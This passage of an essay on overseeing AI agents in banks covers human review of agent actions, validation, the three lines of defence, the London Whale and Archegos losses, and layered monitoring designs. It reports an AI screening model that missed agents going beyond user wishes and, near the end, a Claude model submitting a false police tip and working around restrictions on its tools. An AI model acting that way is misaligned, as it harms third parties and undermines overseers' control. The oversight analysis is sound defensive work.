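*How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021) tested fraud analysts on real transactions under three conditions: the transaction data alone, the data with a model's fraud score, and the data with the score and an explanation of it. Analysts were most accurate, but slowest, with the data alone. Adding an explanation to the score helped, but not enough to make up for the score's effect. The experiment involved few analysts, so the exact differences matter less than the direction, which is a concern for any bank that puts a score at the top of the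 reviewer's screen.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A disputes officer may well help with a case that depends on a phone call with the merchant but add nothing to matching transaction numbers.

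Some of the best data on human review of agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

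Anthropic interprets this as a change in method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether the interruptions come in time or stop the right actions. A bank also can't always reverse a payment the way software developers can usually undo a bad edit.

Most requests may deserve approval, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are rubber-stamping either. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 refunds, of which 20 are wrong, and each refuses 30. If the first officer's refusals include 15 of the wrong refunds and the second officer's include only one, the first has caught 75% of the errors and the second 5%, though both have an approval rate of 97%. A bank that monitors approval rates, as the Board's draft suggests, would spot an officer who never refuses anything, but it couldn't tell these two apart.

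To address approval fatigue, Anthropic had a second AI model screen actions and block the dangerous ones. In its tests, the screening wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That miss rate would be poor for a hard limit on payments, but the screening might still do better than a tired person who approves nearly everything.

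### A trial in which tiered review worked

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every breast screening scan. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans needed two readers. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-scoring scans, marks on the suspicious areas.

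Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers detected and the workload. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet*, including interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next one is due:

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
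| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The interval cancers matter most for safety, since a system could find more cancers at screening and still miss the dangerous ones. There were 12% fewer per woman, but chance could explain that difference (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of those might never have caused harm.

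MASAI measured the whole arrangement, so it can't show how often a radiologist corrected the software. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) suggests that radiologists are poor at catching its mistakes. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When they were wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%. The two studies are compatible because an arrangement can work well when the software is usually right and directs people's attention to the right places, even if those people would struggle to overrule it.

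The refund agent's arrangement resembles the one in the MASAI trial, except that a person read every scan in MASAI and nobody reads most of the small refunds. The trial therefore supports using one reviewer where a bank now has two, but provides little evidence about using none. The credit-limit agent is a closer match because a credit officer decides every case. A bank could add a second officer only for the proposals that a well-tested risk model rates as most likely to be wrong.

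A bank could also copy the trial's method by randomly assigning disputes to two review arrangements for three months, then comparing losses, complaints and successful appeals. MASAI took place in one Swedish region with one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists, so other medical programmes need to check that they get similar results, and a bank has at least as much reason to test its own arrangement.

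### What reviewers need

The radiologists in MASAI could look at the scan itself. A disputes officer who reads only the agent's summary has no comparable evidence. If the agent matched the charge to the wrong merchant, its summary will be a convincing account of the wrong charge. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a US child welfare hotline where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and a software fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the details of the call and could look up the family's records, so they didn't depend on the score to understand the case.

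The refund screen could likewise show the officer the customer's message and the payment records first, and reveal the agent's proposal only after the officer enters a provisional decision. This takes longer, so a bank might use it only for the largest refunds and a random sample of the others.

The time reviewers can spend on each case depends on the number of cases. If two officers have a combined 15 working hours, they can spend three minutes on each of 300 refunds. If a busy season brings 450, the usual response is to cut the time to two minutes each. A safer rule would hold refunds over $200 until the next day once the queue is full. The agent's speed would then depend on how fast people can check its work, and managers could see from the delay that they need more officers.

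Officers also need to find out when they were wrong, and in most review queues they don't. A later fraud report or a successful appeal should go back to the person who made the decision. Sampling gives some feedback on the agent, but slowly. If a share *p* of small refunds are wrong and an officer checks *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of refunds are wrong and officers check 20 a day, they have about an 18% chance of catching at least one error on any given day. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 300 checks, or three working weeks. By then, an agent that closes 2,000 disputes a day will have made about 420 errors. If officers recognise only half the errors they see, reaching 95% takes about six weeks.

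Planting false cases is a quicker way to test the officers themselves. Airports add images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. Each month, a bank could add 50 made-up disputes with known errors to the queue and block any payments on them. If an officer refuses 20 of them, the catch rate is 40%, which can't be worked out from approval rates. Planted cases also make errors more common in the queue, which should help officers notice the real ones.

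Refusing must also be as easy as approving. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably, and payment for good performance had no consistent effect. The payment result casts doubt on the Board's suggestion that firms reward careful review, although a month-long bonus for a bank officer is different from a small payment in an online experiment. Making refusal easier is the safer choice, because an officer who can approve with one click but must fill in six fields to refuse saves time by approving.

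The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. An officer with 29 seconds to review each refund is in that position. If the head of cards sets the officers' targets and also wants faster refunds, an officer who refuses many of the agent's proposals may look slow. The officers who are best at catching errors could then get the worst performance reviews.

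## Who independently checks the people and systems that run the agents?

The head of cards has a stake in faster refunds, so someone outside the card department has to check the agent, its limits and the officers who review its work. Banks give that job to risk and compliance staff, internal auditors and sometimes outside firms. Supervisors examine the whole arrangement. In several of the largest banking losses of the past twenty years, people in these jobs saw signs of trouble but lacked the skill, evidence or authority to act on them.

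### What independence requires

In their 2011 guidance on models, American regulators said that effective challenge depends on a checker's incentives, competence and influence. In practice, these depend largely on the checker's reporting line, pay, access to evidence and power to stop a launch.

The people who test the refund agent should answer to the chief risk officer, and internal auditors should answer to the board's audit committee, so that the head of cards can't overrule or dismiss either group. Formal reporting lines don't guarantee this independence. In *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) observed that most risk functions formally report to the board but deal with senior management day to day. They warned that control staff may come to share the views of the risk-takers they work with.

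A tester whose bonus depends on the card department's profits, or on launching by June, has a reason to overlook problems. Arndorfer and Minto noted that business units still pay considerably more than control functions and have more senior staff, so testers may also lack the expertise to challenge a complex model. Agents probably make this worse, because someone who can find the weaknesses in a language-model agent can often earn more by building one.

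Checkers also need evidence that doesn't come from the people they are checking. At Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised positions for more than a year before the bank discovered them in 2008. Back-office and risk staff made several inquiries, but Kerviel gave false explanations and nobody challenged them forcefully enough. A validator who reads only the card team's summary of the refund agent is likewise relying on an account from the people she is checking. She needs the full logs, the prompt, the list of tools and a copy of the agent that she can run herself.

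Finally, the validator needs to be able to block a launch. The bank could keep the agent's identity inactive in its registry until she approves the agent, so that the payment system would reject it if the card team launched it anyway. A senior executive might still overrule her, but would have to do so by name and on the record. She should also have a deadline, because she may be blamed for a bad launch but get no credit for a good one, which gives her a reason to delay.

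### Validating a credit score, then an agent

For a credit-scoring model, validators first check conceptual soundness, meaning whether the theory, data and assumptions suit the model's purpose. Then they compare its predictions with outcomes. If the model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank should see about 200 defaults. If defaults are independent, the number should usually fall between about 170 and 230, so 290 would suggest that something is wrong. After launch, the bank keeps making these comparisons and watches for changes in who applies.

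An agent makes all of this harder because the bank can't inspect most suppliers' language models closely enough to judge how they reach an answer. Validators can still ask whether each step needs a language model. The refund agent, for example, needs one to read the customer's message but not to match two transaction numbers, which ordinary code can do perfectly.

Outcome testing requires many cases because serious errors may be rare. If the agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent test cases, the bank can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about

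3 / *n*

Showing that the rate is under 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake. The result holds only if the test cases resemble real ones. It is also weak evidence about attacks, because attackers look for the unusual cases that a random sample leaves out.

The test also applies only to one combination of model, prompt, tools and permissions. An agent that is safe with a tool for reading transactions may misuse a tool for emailing merchants. Five optional tools allow 32 combinations, so a bank avoids a lot of testing by choosing one combination and having the software reject any other.

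When the supplier releases a new model, the bank can run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 disputes. If their answers differ on 40, people need to review only those 40. Because a model's answers vary between runs, the bank should first run the old version twice to see how often its answers change. Comparing the old and new versions will miss any error that both make.

None of these checks work if the bank doesn't know that the supplier's model has changed. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, want firms to log the supplier's model and version for every decision, and contracts to guarantee replay access. With replay access, the bank can rerun the supplier's decision stage on the logged version with altered inputs. This requires much less from the supplier than handing over the model.

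How much agents undermine the old method is debatable. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) argue in *The Agentic Regulator* that one-time validation can't cope with systems that keep learning, and that periodic reviews are insufficient. Their argument fits a trading agent that retrains itself on market data. But the model inside a refund agent usually stays fixed between releases, so most changes come from a new version, prompt or tool, and a bank can require a test after each one. An agent that remembers past cases falls in between, because its behaviour may shift without a release.

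Monitoring mostly detects change, so it can miss errors that were present from the start. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's policy page said he couldn't. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and awarded him about C$812. Aldridge and Krawciw note that the error had probably been there since the chatbot's launch, so a monitor comparing the chatbot with its own past behaviour would have rated it stable. To catch the error, someone would have had to compare the chatbot's answers with the policy before customers used it.

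### Who the checkers answer to

| Checker | Answers to | Work on the refund agent | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second line | Chief risk or compliance officer | Tests the agent before launch and after changes | Can refuse approval, if the bank allows it |
| Internal audit | Board's audit committee | Checks that the tests took place and that the limits match policy | Usually none; reports its findings |
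| External auditor | Shareholders | Checks whether errors could distort the accounts | None |
| Outside assurance firm | Whoever hires it | Assesses the agent against an agreed standard | Depends on the contract |
| Supervisor | The public, under law | Judges whether the bank's controls are adequate | Can restrict the bank's business |

The second line and internal audit should not share the work. If auditors helped design the agent's tests, they would later have to judge their own design. Their job is to check whether the validators were competent, independent and thorough, which they can do by repeating a few of the tests.

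External auditors may never look at the refund agent. Its daily cap limits refunds to about $18 million a year. At a bank with $5 billion in annual profit, an auditor using the common threshold of 5% of profit would consider errors material at around $250 million. A fault that wrongly refused thousands of honest customers might not change the accounts enough for an auditor to notice.

Outside assurance firms can bring skills that a small bank lacks, but their certificates differ in what they cover. The assurance provider EthicAI notes that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, certifies an organisation's management system and does not test whether human oversight of a particular model works. A certified supplier could still sell an agent whose approval screen nobody reads. EthicAI wants assessors to examine each use of AI and show which evidence supports each conclusion.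 It also warns that an agent's certified scope can become outdated as teams reuse the agent elsewhere.

The bank or supplier usually pays the assurance firm, which gives the firm a reason to be lenient. A bank can reduce this problem by having its audit committee choose the firm and by requiring the full findings as well as the certificate.

Supervisors have no such customer to please and can compare many banks, but they examine each bank only periodically and rely heavily on what it tells them.

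### The London Whale

JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012, even though it had a risk function, a model review group, internal auditors and resident supervisors. The losses came from its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. One London trader's positions were so large that rivals called him the London Whale. In early 2013, the bank's task force and a US Senate subcommittee each published a report reconstructing the events.

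In January 2012 the office was exceeding its limit on value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on rare bad days. Executives temporarily raised the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month the bank switched the office to a new VaR model, which halved its VaR from $132 million to $66 million even though the risk itself had not halved. The portfolio's net size roughly tripled in the first quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

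The model came from an employee of the office who had never built a VaR model before. It ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. One formula was also wrong. To measure how much a rate had changed, it should have divided the difference between the new and old values by their average, but it divided by their sum:

intended: (110 − 100) / 105 = 9.5%

actual: (110 − 100) / 210 = 4.8%

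The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change looked half as large as it was. The task force concluded that this had probably lowered the VaR.

The model review group was supposed to catch such faults. It knew about the manual spreadsheets, required only limited testing against past results and approved the model anyway. The task force found some evidence that the group had rushed its review under pressure from the office. After the losses became public in May, JPMorgan returned to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

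Other warnings didn't depend on that model. The office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year, but none of the breaches automatically stopped trading. In late February, another risk measure indicated that the portfolio could lose as much as $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the final loss. A senior risk officer in the office dismissed the numbers as "garbage".

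Internal auditors criticised the office's controls in a report dated 30 March, a week after the office's head ordered the traders to stop. The Senate subcommittee also faulted the OCC, the bank's supervisor, for failing to pursue reports of limit breaches it had received. JPMorgan later paid regulators more than $1 billion in penalties.

A card department could do something similar on a small scale. Suppose the refund agent keeps reaching its $50,000 daily cap, and the department proposes a new fraud score that makes the refunds look safer and justifies a higher cap. The new score may be better, but the bank should run both scores side by side for a month and keep the old cap in the meantime, especially since the request comes from the people the cap restricts.

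### The case against the three lines

The UK Parliament set up a commission on banking standards after banks rigged the LIBOR interest rate. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the commission concluded that the three lines model had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had become blurred, control staff lacked the status to challenge the front line, and in much of the system people followed procedures without using judgement. The commission was writing about British banks, but its criticism also fits the JPMorgan case well.

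Defenders of the three lines model argue that it produced poor results because firms adopted it half-heartedly. Daisley, McGuire and colleagues make this case in *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, a paper from the consultancy Oliver Wyman. The argument is plausible, since a bank whose control functions lack authority is not following the model. But the same argument could excuse any failure. If so many well-funded banks struggle to apply the model properly, that difficulty counts against the model too.

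Many banks, including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander, have tried to fix the three lines of defence model by revising their frameworks, according to Risk.net's *The three lines of defence*. Some added intermediate lines, and others assigned staff according to what they do. Dealers complained that placing risk controllers in the business units was expensive and left the first line top-heavy. A senior risk manager at a large US bank thought the model was about 80% of the way to maturity, up from 30% three or four years earlier.

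Howard Davies, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, and Maria Zhivitskaya reviewed the dispute in a 2018 article on whether the model is a robust framework or "just lines in the sand". They took the criticisms seriously but were not persuaded that anyone had a better replacement. Davies was then chairman of the Royal Bank of Scotland, so he was judging a system he had to oversee.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' looser 2020 version doesn't resolve the problem, because blurred responsibility was one of the commission's main complaints. Flexibility and clear responsibility are easier to combine for a single agent than for a whole bank. Engineers, officers and risk staff can all help design the refund limits, as long as one named person is responsible for the decision and someone who didn't make it can block it.

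The evidence for and against the three lines model is weak. Investigators write reports about banks whose controls failed, but not about losses that validators prevented. No experiment has compared banks assigned three lines with banks assigned a different structure.

### Adding a fourth line

Arndorfer and Minto proposed treating external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line of defence. Both would stay outside the bank but have a defined role in its controls, and they would share more information with internal auditors. For example, an internal auditor who found that officers were approving refunds without reading them could tell the supervisor, who might have seen the same problem at other banks and could suggest where to look.

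Before UBS's heavy losses on US mortgages in 2007, its internal auditors reviewed the critical trading desk and found weaknesses, but they took months to finalise their report. A supervisor who had seen the draft might have acted sooner.

The proposal's weakness is that external auditors and regulators have failed too. The commission found that auditors had not exposed the risks building up in banks before the financial crisis, and that regulators had accepted narrow compliance with rules as evidence of prudence. It also thought that banks had appeared to outsource their responsibility to the regulator. Calling the supervisor a line of defence could encourage banks to do this, and a supervisor that had helped shape a bank's controls might be slower to condemn them.

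Arndorfer and Minto also acknowledge that people may change what they write down if they expect outsiders to read it, and that one bank's audit files may contain confidential facts about another. They therefore want rules on who can see what, and they accept that more information doesn't always improve control.

### Two designs for overseeing agents

Newer proposals would build much of the oversight into software. Kurshan and colleagues published one in December 2025. Aldridge and Krawciw published another in August 2026 and revised it in November. Both proposals have four layers, but the layers in one don't correspond to those in the other.

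| Proposal | Layer | What it does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurshan and colleagues | Self-regulation | Restricts each model as it runs | Related methods worked in earlier simulations |
| | Firm-level governance | Combines signals from all the firm's models | Design only |
| | Regulator-hosted agents | Look for patterns across firms | Design only |
| | Independent audit blocks | Give third-party assurance | Design only |
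| Aldridge and Krawciw | Policy | Reviews the goal the agent pursues | Case studies |
| | Engineering | Detects drift and caps actions | Drift monitors tested on synthetic data; caps untested |
| | Composition | Checks chains of suppliers and tools | Case studies |
| | Systemic | Discloses shared dependencies | Case studies and an illustrative simulation |

In the design by Kurshan and colleagues, software running alongside the refund agent would check its behaviour within milliseconds and pause it if it crossed a limit. A central system would collect signals from all the bank's agents so that risk staff could notice several failing at once. Software run by the regulator would receive anonymised data from many banks and check it for collusion and other patterns that no single bank can see. It could also require each bank's software to apply changes, such as a new threshold for bias. Outside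 auditors would run their own modules and sign their findings cryptographically, so that any alteration could be detected.

The design calls for redundant checks from different suppliers, some based on simple rules, which should make it harder for one attack to disable them all. The layer nearest the agent is fast because it runs in the same execution context as the model, but it shares the weakness of other built-in checks. A bank would still need a separate check at the payment system.

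Kurshan and colleagues illustrate the design with spoofing, in which a trader places orders it means to cancel in order to move the price. In earlier simulations by several research groups, trading agents learned to spoof without being told to. One group trained a second model to detect spoofing, and the trading agent eventually had to trade honestly to escape detection. In other work, changes to an agent's training greatly reduced spoofing. Kurshan and colleagues only describe where these earlier methods would fit in their design. They did not build the four layers or run them together, so the case study does not show that the layered controls quarantine harmful behaviour in real time, although the abstract presents it that way.

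Aldridge and Krawciw start with the agent's goal. A payment-fraud model has to weigh the cost of missing a fraud against the cost of turning away an honest customer, and they want someone outside the model's team to approve both figures. The same reasoning applies to refunds. If *h* is the cost of refusing an honest claim and *f* the cost of paying a false one, the cheapest rule is to refuse when the probability of a false claim exceeds

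*h* / (*h* + *f*)

Suppose a false claim costs the bank $84. If the bank values the harm from refusing an honest customer at $336, the agent should refuse only when it is more than 80% sure that the claim is false. If the card department values that harm at $21, the threshold falls to 20%. With the same accuracy, the agent would then refuse far more honest people. A validator who checked only the agent's accuracy would miss the most important decision, which is how to value the harm from refusing an honest customer.

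One proposal for the engineering layer is to have someone independent of the development team set the limits on what an agent can do alone, both per action and in total. Then the head of cards couldn't raise the $200 limit before Christmas without independent approval.

They also built a monitor to detect when a model's behaviour drifts from what validators approved. It measures how confident the model was when it was wrong. When the model wrongly declines an honest payment, the monitor's ratio is the decline threshold divided by the model's estimated probability of fraud. In their example, the threshold is about 9%, so a wrong decline at an estimate of 10% gives a ratio of 0.91, a near miss, while one at 50% gives 0.18. If the overall ratio falls, the model has become more confident in its wrong decisions.

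The test used 500 simulated batches of 1,000 payments each. After batch 300, the model began treating one group of customers as riskier for no good reason. The share of that group's honest payments that were declined rose from 11% to 25%, while the share for everyone else fell to 5%. The overall share of payments declined stayed the same, and neither that figure nor fraud losses ever triggered an alarm. The new monitor triggered one after 13 batches.

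This result is useful because a bank that watched only its totals would have missed serious unfairness. But it comes from invented data with one sudden change. When Aldridge and Krawciw made the change weaker, the monitor caught 83% of cases at the same alarm setting. The monitor also needs data on which payments were fraudulent, and banks may get that only weeks later. The mathematics assumes that the system chooses whatever minimises a defined cost. A fraud score with a threshold fits that description, but a language model answering an angry customer may not.

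Their trading simulation gives some support for replay access. With replay, the monitor detected a change after 7 periods, compared with 55 when it could only observe decisions. Across many simulations, the monitor without replay was about three times slower on average.

The systemic layer would have firms tell supervisors which data and model suppliers their agents share. In an accompanying simulation, the chance that two trading agents lose money together rises from 39.2% in calm markets to 79.3% under stress. Aldridge and Krawciw chose the settings to produce those numbers, so the simulation illustrates a mechanism but doesn't measure the size of the danger.

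### Data, cost and regulators' capacity

Regulator-hosted software would need data that banks have good reasons to protect. For example, an agent's records may contain evidence for a suspicious activity report, which American banks must file on possible financial crime and must not disclose to the person concerned. Removing names may not be enough, because if only one bank offers a certain loan in a region, anyone who knows the market can identify it. Kurshan and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individual contributions, or cryptographic methods that let firms compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. The noise in differential privacy can also hide the small patterns the regulator wants to find.

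The cost would probably be hardest on small banks, which would need engineers to connect each agent and specialists to interpret the alarms. EthicAI says few people can apply AI guidance to a specific system. Many larger firms may also have little AI governance in place. In filings by 100 of the largest US money managers, Aldridge and Krawciw found that 75 disclosed using AI, but only 24 of those disclosed a formal governance policy. Some of the others may have policies they didn't mention.

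Regulators would need many more staff. If 200 firms each ran 50 agents and sent one summary per agent every hour, the regulator would receive 240,000 summaries a day. If one in a thousand raised an alarm and each alarm took two hours to investigate, the work would occupy 60 people full-time. Even federal guidance on agents is still to come in the United States, so a live national monitoring system there is a long way off.

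Compulsory software changes can make it harder to decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. If a regulator's new threshold caused the refund agent to reject honest customers, the bank could reasonably say that it had done what the regulator required. GFMA wants guidance to remain principles-based, so it would presumably object to regulators issuing guidance as code.

Banks can adopt several of the less ambitious ideas without waiting for regulators, such as logging model versions, negotiating replay access and having the second line approve the ceilings. Supervisors could then pick 20 disputes during an ordinary inspection and ask the bank to rerun them. This would quickly show whether the bank can reconstruct what its agent did and why, although 20 cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

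## What has to reach senior management and the board?

Validators and auditors can find a fault in an agent, but often only a senior manager can approve a fix that has drawbacks such as slower refunds or higher staffing costs. Management reporting should bring the fault to that manager in time to act. Reporting works as a control only if some possible result would change what the manager does. A weekly chart that nobody would act on, whatever it showed, does not make the bank safer.

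### From a log entry to a decision

Suppose the refund agent's supplier releases a new language model on a Monday night, and the agent starts mixing up the cards of customers who have two. On Tuesday it tries to refund the wrong card 130 times. The automated checks deny every attempt, so the bank loses nothing. For each denial, the audit log records the time, the model version and the rule that stopped the payment.

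A single denial means little, so software counts the denials each day. The count is a risk indicator, a figure the bank tracks to see when a risk is changing. A normal day has about 12 denials, and the bank has set a threshold of 100. When the count passes 100 on Tuesday afternoon, the software starts sending every refund over $50 to an officer and alerts the head of cards and a risk officer in the second line.

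The risk officer sorts the denials by model version and finds that nearly all come from the new one. On Wednesday, a small committee that includes them both returns the agent to the old model. The committee also keeps the $50 ceiling until validators have tested the new version. It records the person responsible and a date to review the restriction in the minutes. The board can wait for its quarterly report because no customer lost money.

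This chain can break in several places. If the log left out the model version, the risk officer might need days to find the cause. If the bank looked only at monthly totals, the bad Tuesday would raise the total from about 360 to 478, which a busy manager could easily ignore. If the committee's next meeting were three weeks away, the agent would handle another 42,000 disputes before then.

The automatic restriction protects the bank most. At many firms a breach only starts a discussion, and the agent keeps running unless someone convinces the others to restrict it. The bank can instead have a breach restrict the agent immediately, until a named person signs to lift the restriction. Some alarms will be false and will delay refunds unnecessarily, so the automatic step should be one the bank can easily undo.

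### Risk appetite in numbers

The Financial Stability Board's June draft gives boards and senior managers a "pivotal role" in keeping AI within a firm's risk appetite. A statement such as "we have a low appetite for customer harm" doesn't help much, because almost any result is arguably consistent with it. A measurable version gives an amount, a period and a consequence. For example, the board might accept up to $40,000 a month in mistaken refunds, and decide that the agent can no longer issue refunds alone if the total exceeds that limit.

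The figures in this table are illustrative, and a real bank would calibrate them on its first few months of data:

| Indicator | Usual level | Amber: head of cards must respond in two days | Red: software restricts the agent at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides (share of escalated refunds that officers refuse) | 3% | Over 6% or under 1% | Over 12% |
| Refused actions (requests that automated checks deny) | 12 a day | 40 a day | 100 a day |
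| Detection time (age of the oldest error found this month) | 15 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Losses (mistaken refunds) | $12,000 a month | $20,000 a month | $40,000 a month |
| Customers affected (honest claims the agent wrongly refused) | 60 a month | 150 a month | 400 a month |

Overrides also need a minimum threshold, because officers who refuse almost nothing may have stopped reading what they approve. Directors will care most about losses, but the bank may not know its losses until merchants and customers complain. One day of complete malfunction could use up the $50,000 daily cap, which is more than the board accepts losing in a month, so the daily indicators have to catch it.

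The head of cards shouldn't be able to change these thresholds alone, given how readily JPMorgan raised a limit before the London Whale losses.

### Archegos

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when one client, Archegos Capital Management, defaulted in March 2021. Archegos managed the fortune of the investor Sung Kook "Bill" Hwang. It made large bets on a few shares through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the client any gains on a share and collects any losses from the client. The client posts collateral in case it can't pay. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, which interviewed more than 80 people over three months.

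People inside the bank knew about the breaches. During 2020, Archegos's potential exposure, an estimate of what the bank could lose if the client defaulted, rose to more than ten times its $20 million limit. A committee of senior business and risk managers discussed Archegos in September, but had no further substantive discussion of it until March 2021. In February 2021, staff proposed a new arrangement under which the collateral would rise automatically with the risk, but Archegos kept putting them off. Bloomberg reported that the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos in the days before the default.

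According to Bloomberg, Paul, Weiss concluded that Credit Suisse's systems had identified the risks but that the business had "systematically ignored" them. *What does Credit Suisse investigation into Archegos fiasco reveal?* (Moharkan, 2021) quotes the Paul, Weiss finding that both lines of defence failed to control the breaches. Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse's Archegos disaster* reports that the business's two joint heads each believed the other was running it. Senior management didn't know the size of the exposure until Archegos collapsed, according to *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss* (Hetzner, 2021).

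The warning therefore reached people who could have acted, but it went no higher. Better data would have changed little, because the bank had no automatic response to a breach, such as blocking new trades until the client posted more collateral. Instead, the remedy depended on persuading a client the business was afraid to lose, even though Archegos had brought in only about $16 million of revenue in 2020.

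The investigation deserves some caution because the bank's own board commissioned it. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess*, a Risk.net commentary, says the investigation "largely validated" the bank's initial response, which included firing several senior executives. But the investigation's main account looks sound, because Britain's PRA and the Federal Reserve later criticised the business just as sharply.

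A card department could repeat the pattern without bad intent. Suppose officers refuse 10% of the agent's escalated refunds for three months, and each month the head of cards replies that the supplier is working on a fix. The indicator is amber, the committee has noted it, and the agent works as before. The bank could turn every amber breach red after a set period, say 30 days, unless a more senior executive signs an extension.

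### Can banks produce the figures?

Credit Suisse had the numbers it needed, but many large banks can't be sure they would. In 2008 some struggled to work out how much they stood to lose if Lehman Brothers failed. The Basel Committee, which sets global standards for banks, responded in January 2013 with BCBS 239, a set of principles on risk data. Eleven of the principles apply to banks, covering topics including governance, accuracy, completeness and timeliness. The largest banks were supposed to comply by January 2016.

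Only two of 31 global banks complied fully with the principles in the Committee's latest count, from 2023, according to GARP, a professional association for risk managers. No principle was fully in place at every bank. The average score, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by just 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. Forvis Mazars (2024), a consultancy, adds that average ratings for governance, timeliness, accuracy and clarity fell over those years, even though more banks complied fully on governance. Governance must therefore have got worse at some of the other banks.

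These ratings are now several years old. A January newsletter from the Basel Committee, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), gave no new count but described similar problems. Banks still find it hard to trace a figure back to its source. Some also struggle to answer unplanned questions in a crisis, when directors most need answers. The Committee thinks practising in calm periods can help.

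The principles were meant for exposures across a whole banking group, not the mistakes of one agent, but the practice run works well here too. A director could ask the card department which customers the agent refused last month under a particular model version, and time how long the answer takes. The logs, appeals, complaints and customer records may sit in four systems that count things differently. If the answer takes three weeks, the bank would be just as slow during a real failure.

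### Deadlines and detection

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It sets deadlines for reporting major technology incidents to regulators:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Initial notice | Within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Intermediate report | Within 72 hours of the initial notice |
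| Final report | Within one month of the latest intermediate report |

To count as major under DORA, an incident must affect a critical service and either involve a malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss or meet at least two further thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected customers or costs above €100,000. Attackers who hijacked the refund agent could well trigger DORA's reporting duties. An agent that refused too many honest customers might not, because DORA defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of a firm's systems. A bank therefore needs internal deadlines for reporting bad decisions as well as intrusions.

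The deadlines also depend on the bank noticing a problem, and a case at Anthropic this year shows how long that can take. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

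Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, nine days after that. The police had already flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives, but they called the delay "unacceptable". *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) presents this case alongside others in which Claude worked around restrictions on data or on its own tools. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

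A deadline that starts when a firm becomes aware of a problem would have applied only to the last nine days, after 72 days had already passed. If the refund agent got 1% of its 2,000 daily disputes wrong and nobody noticed for 72 days, it would make 1,440 mistakes.

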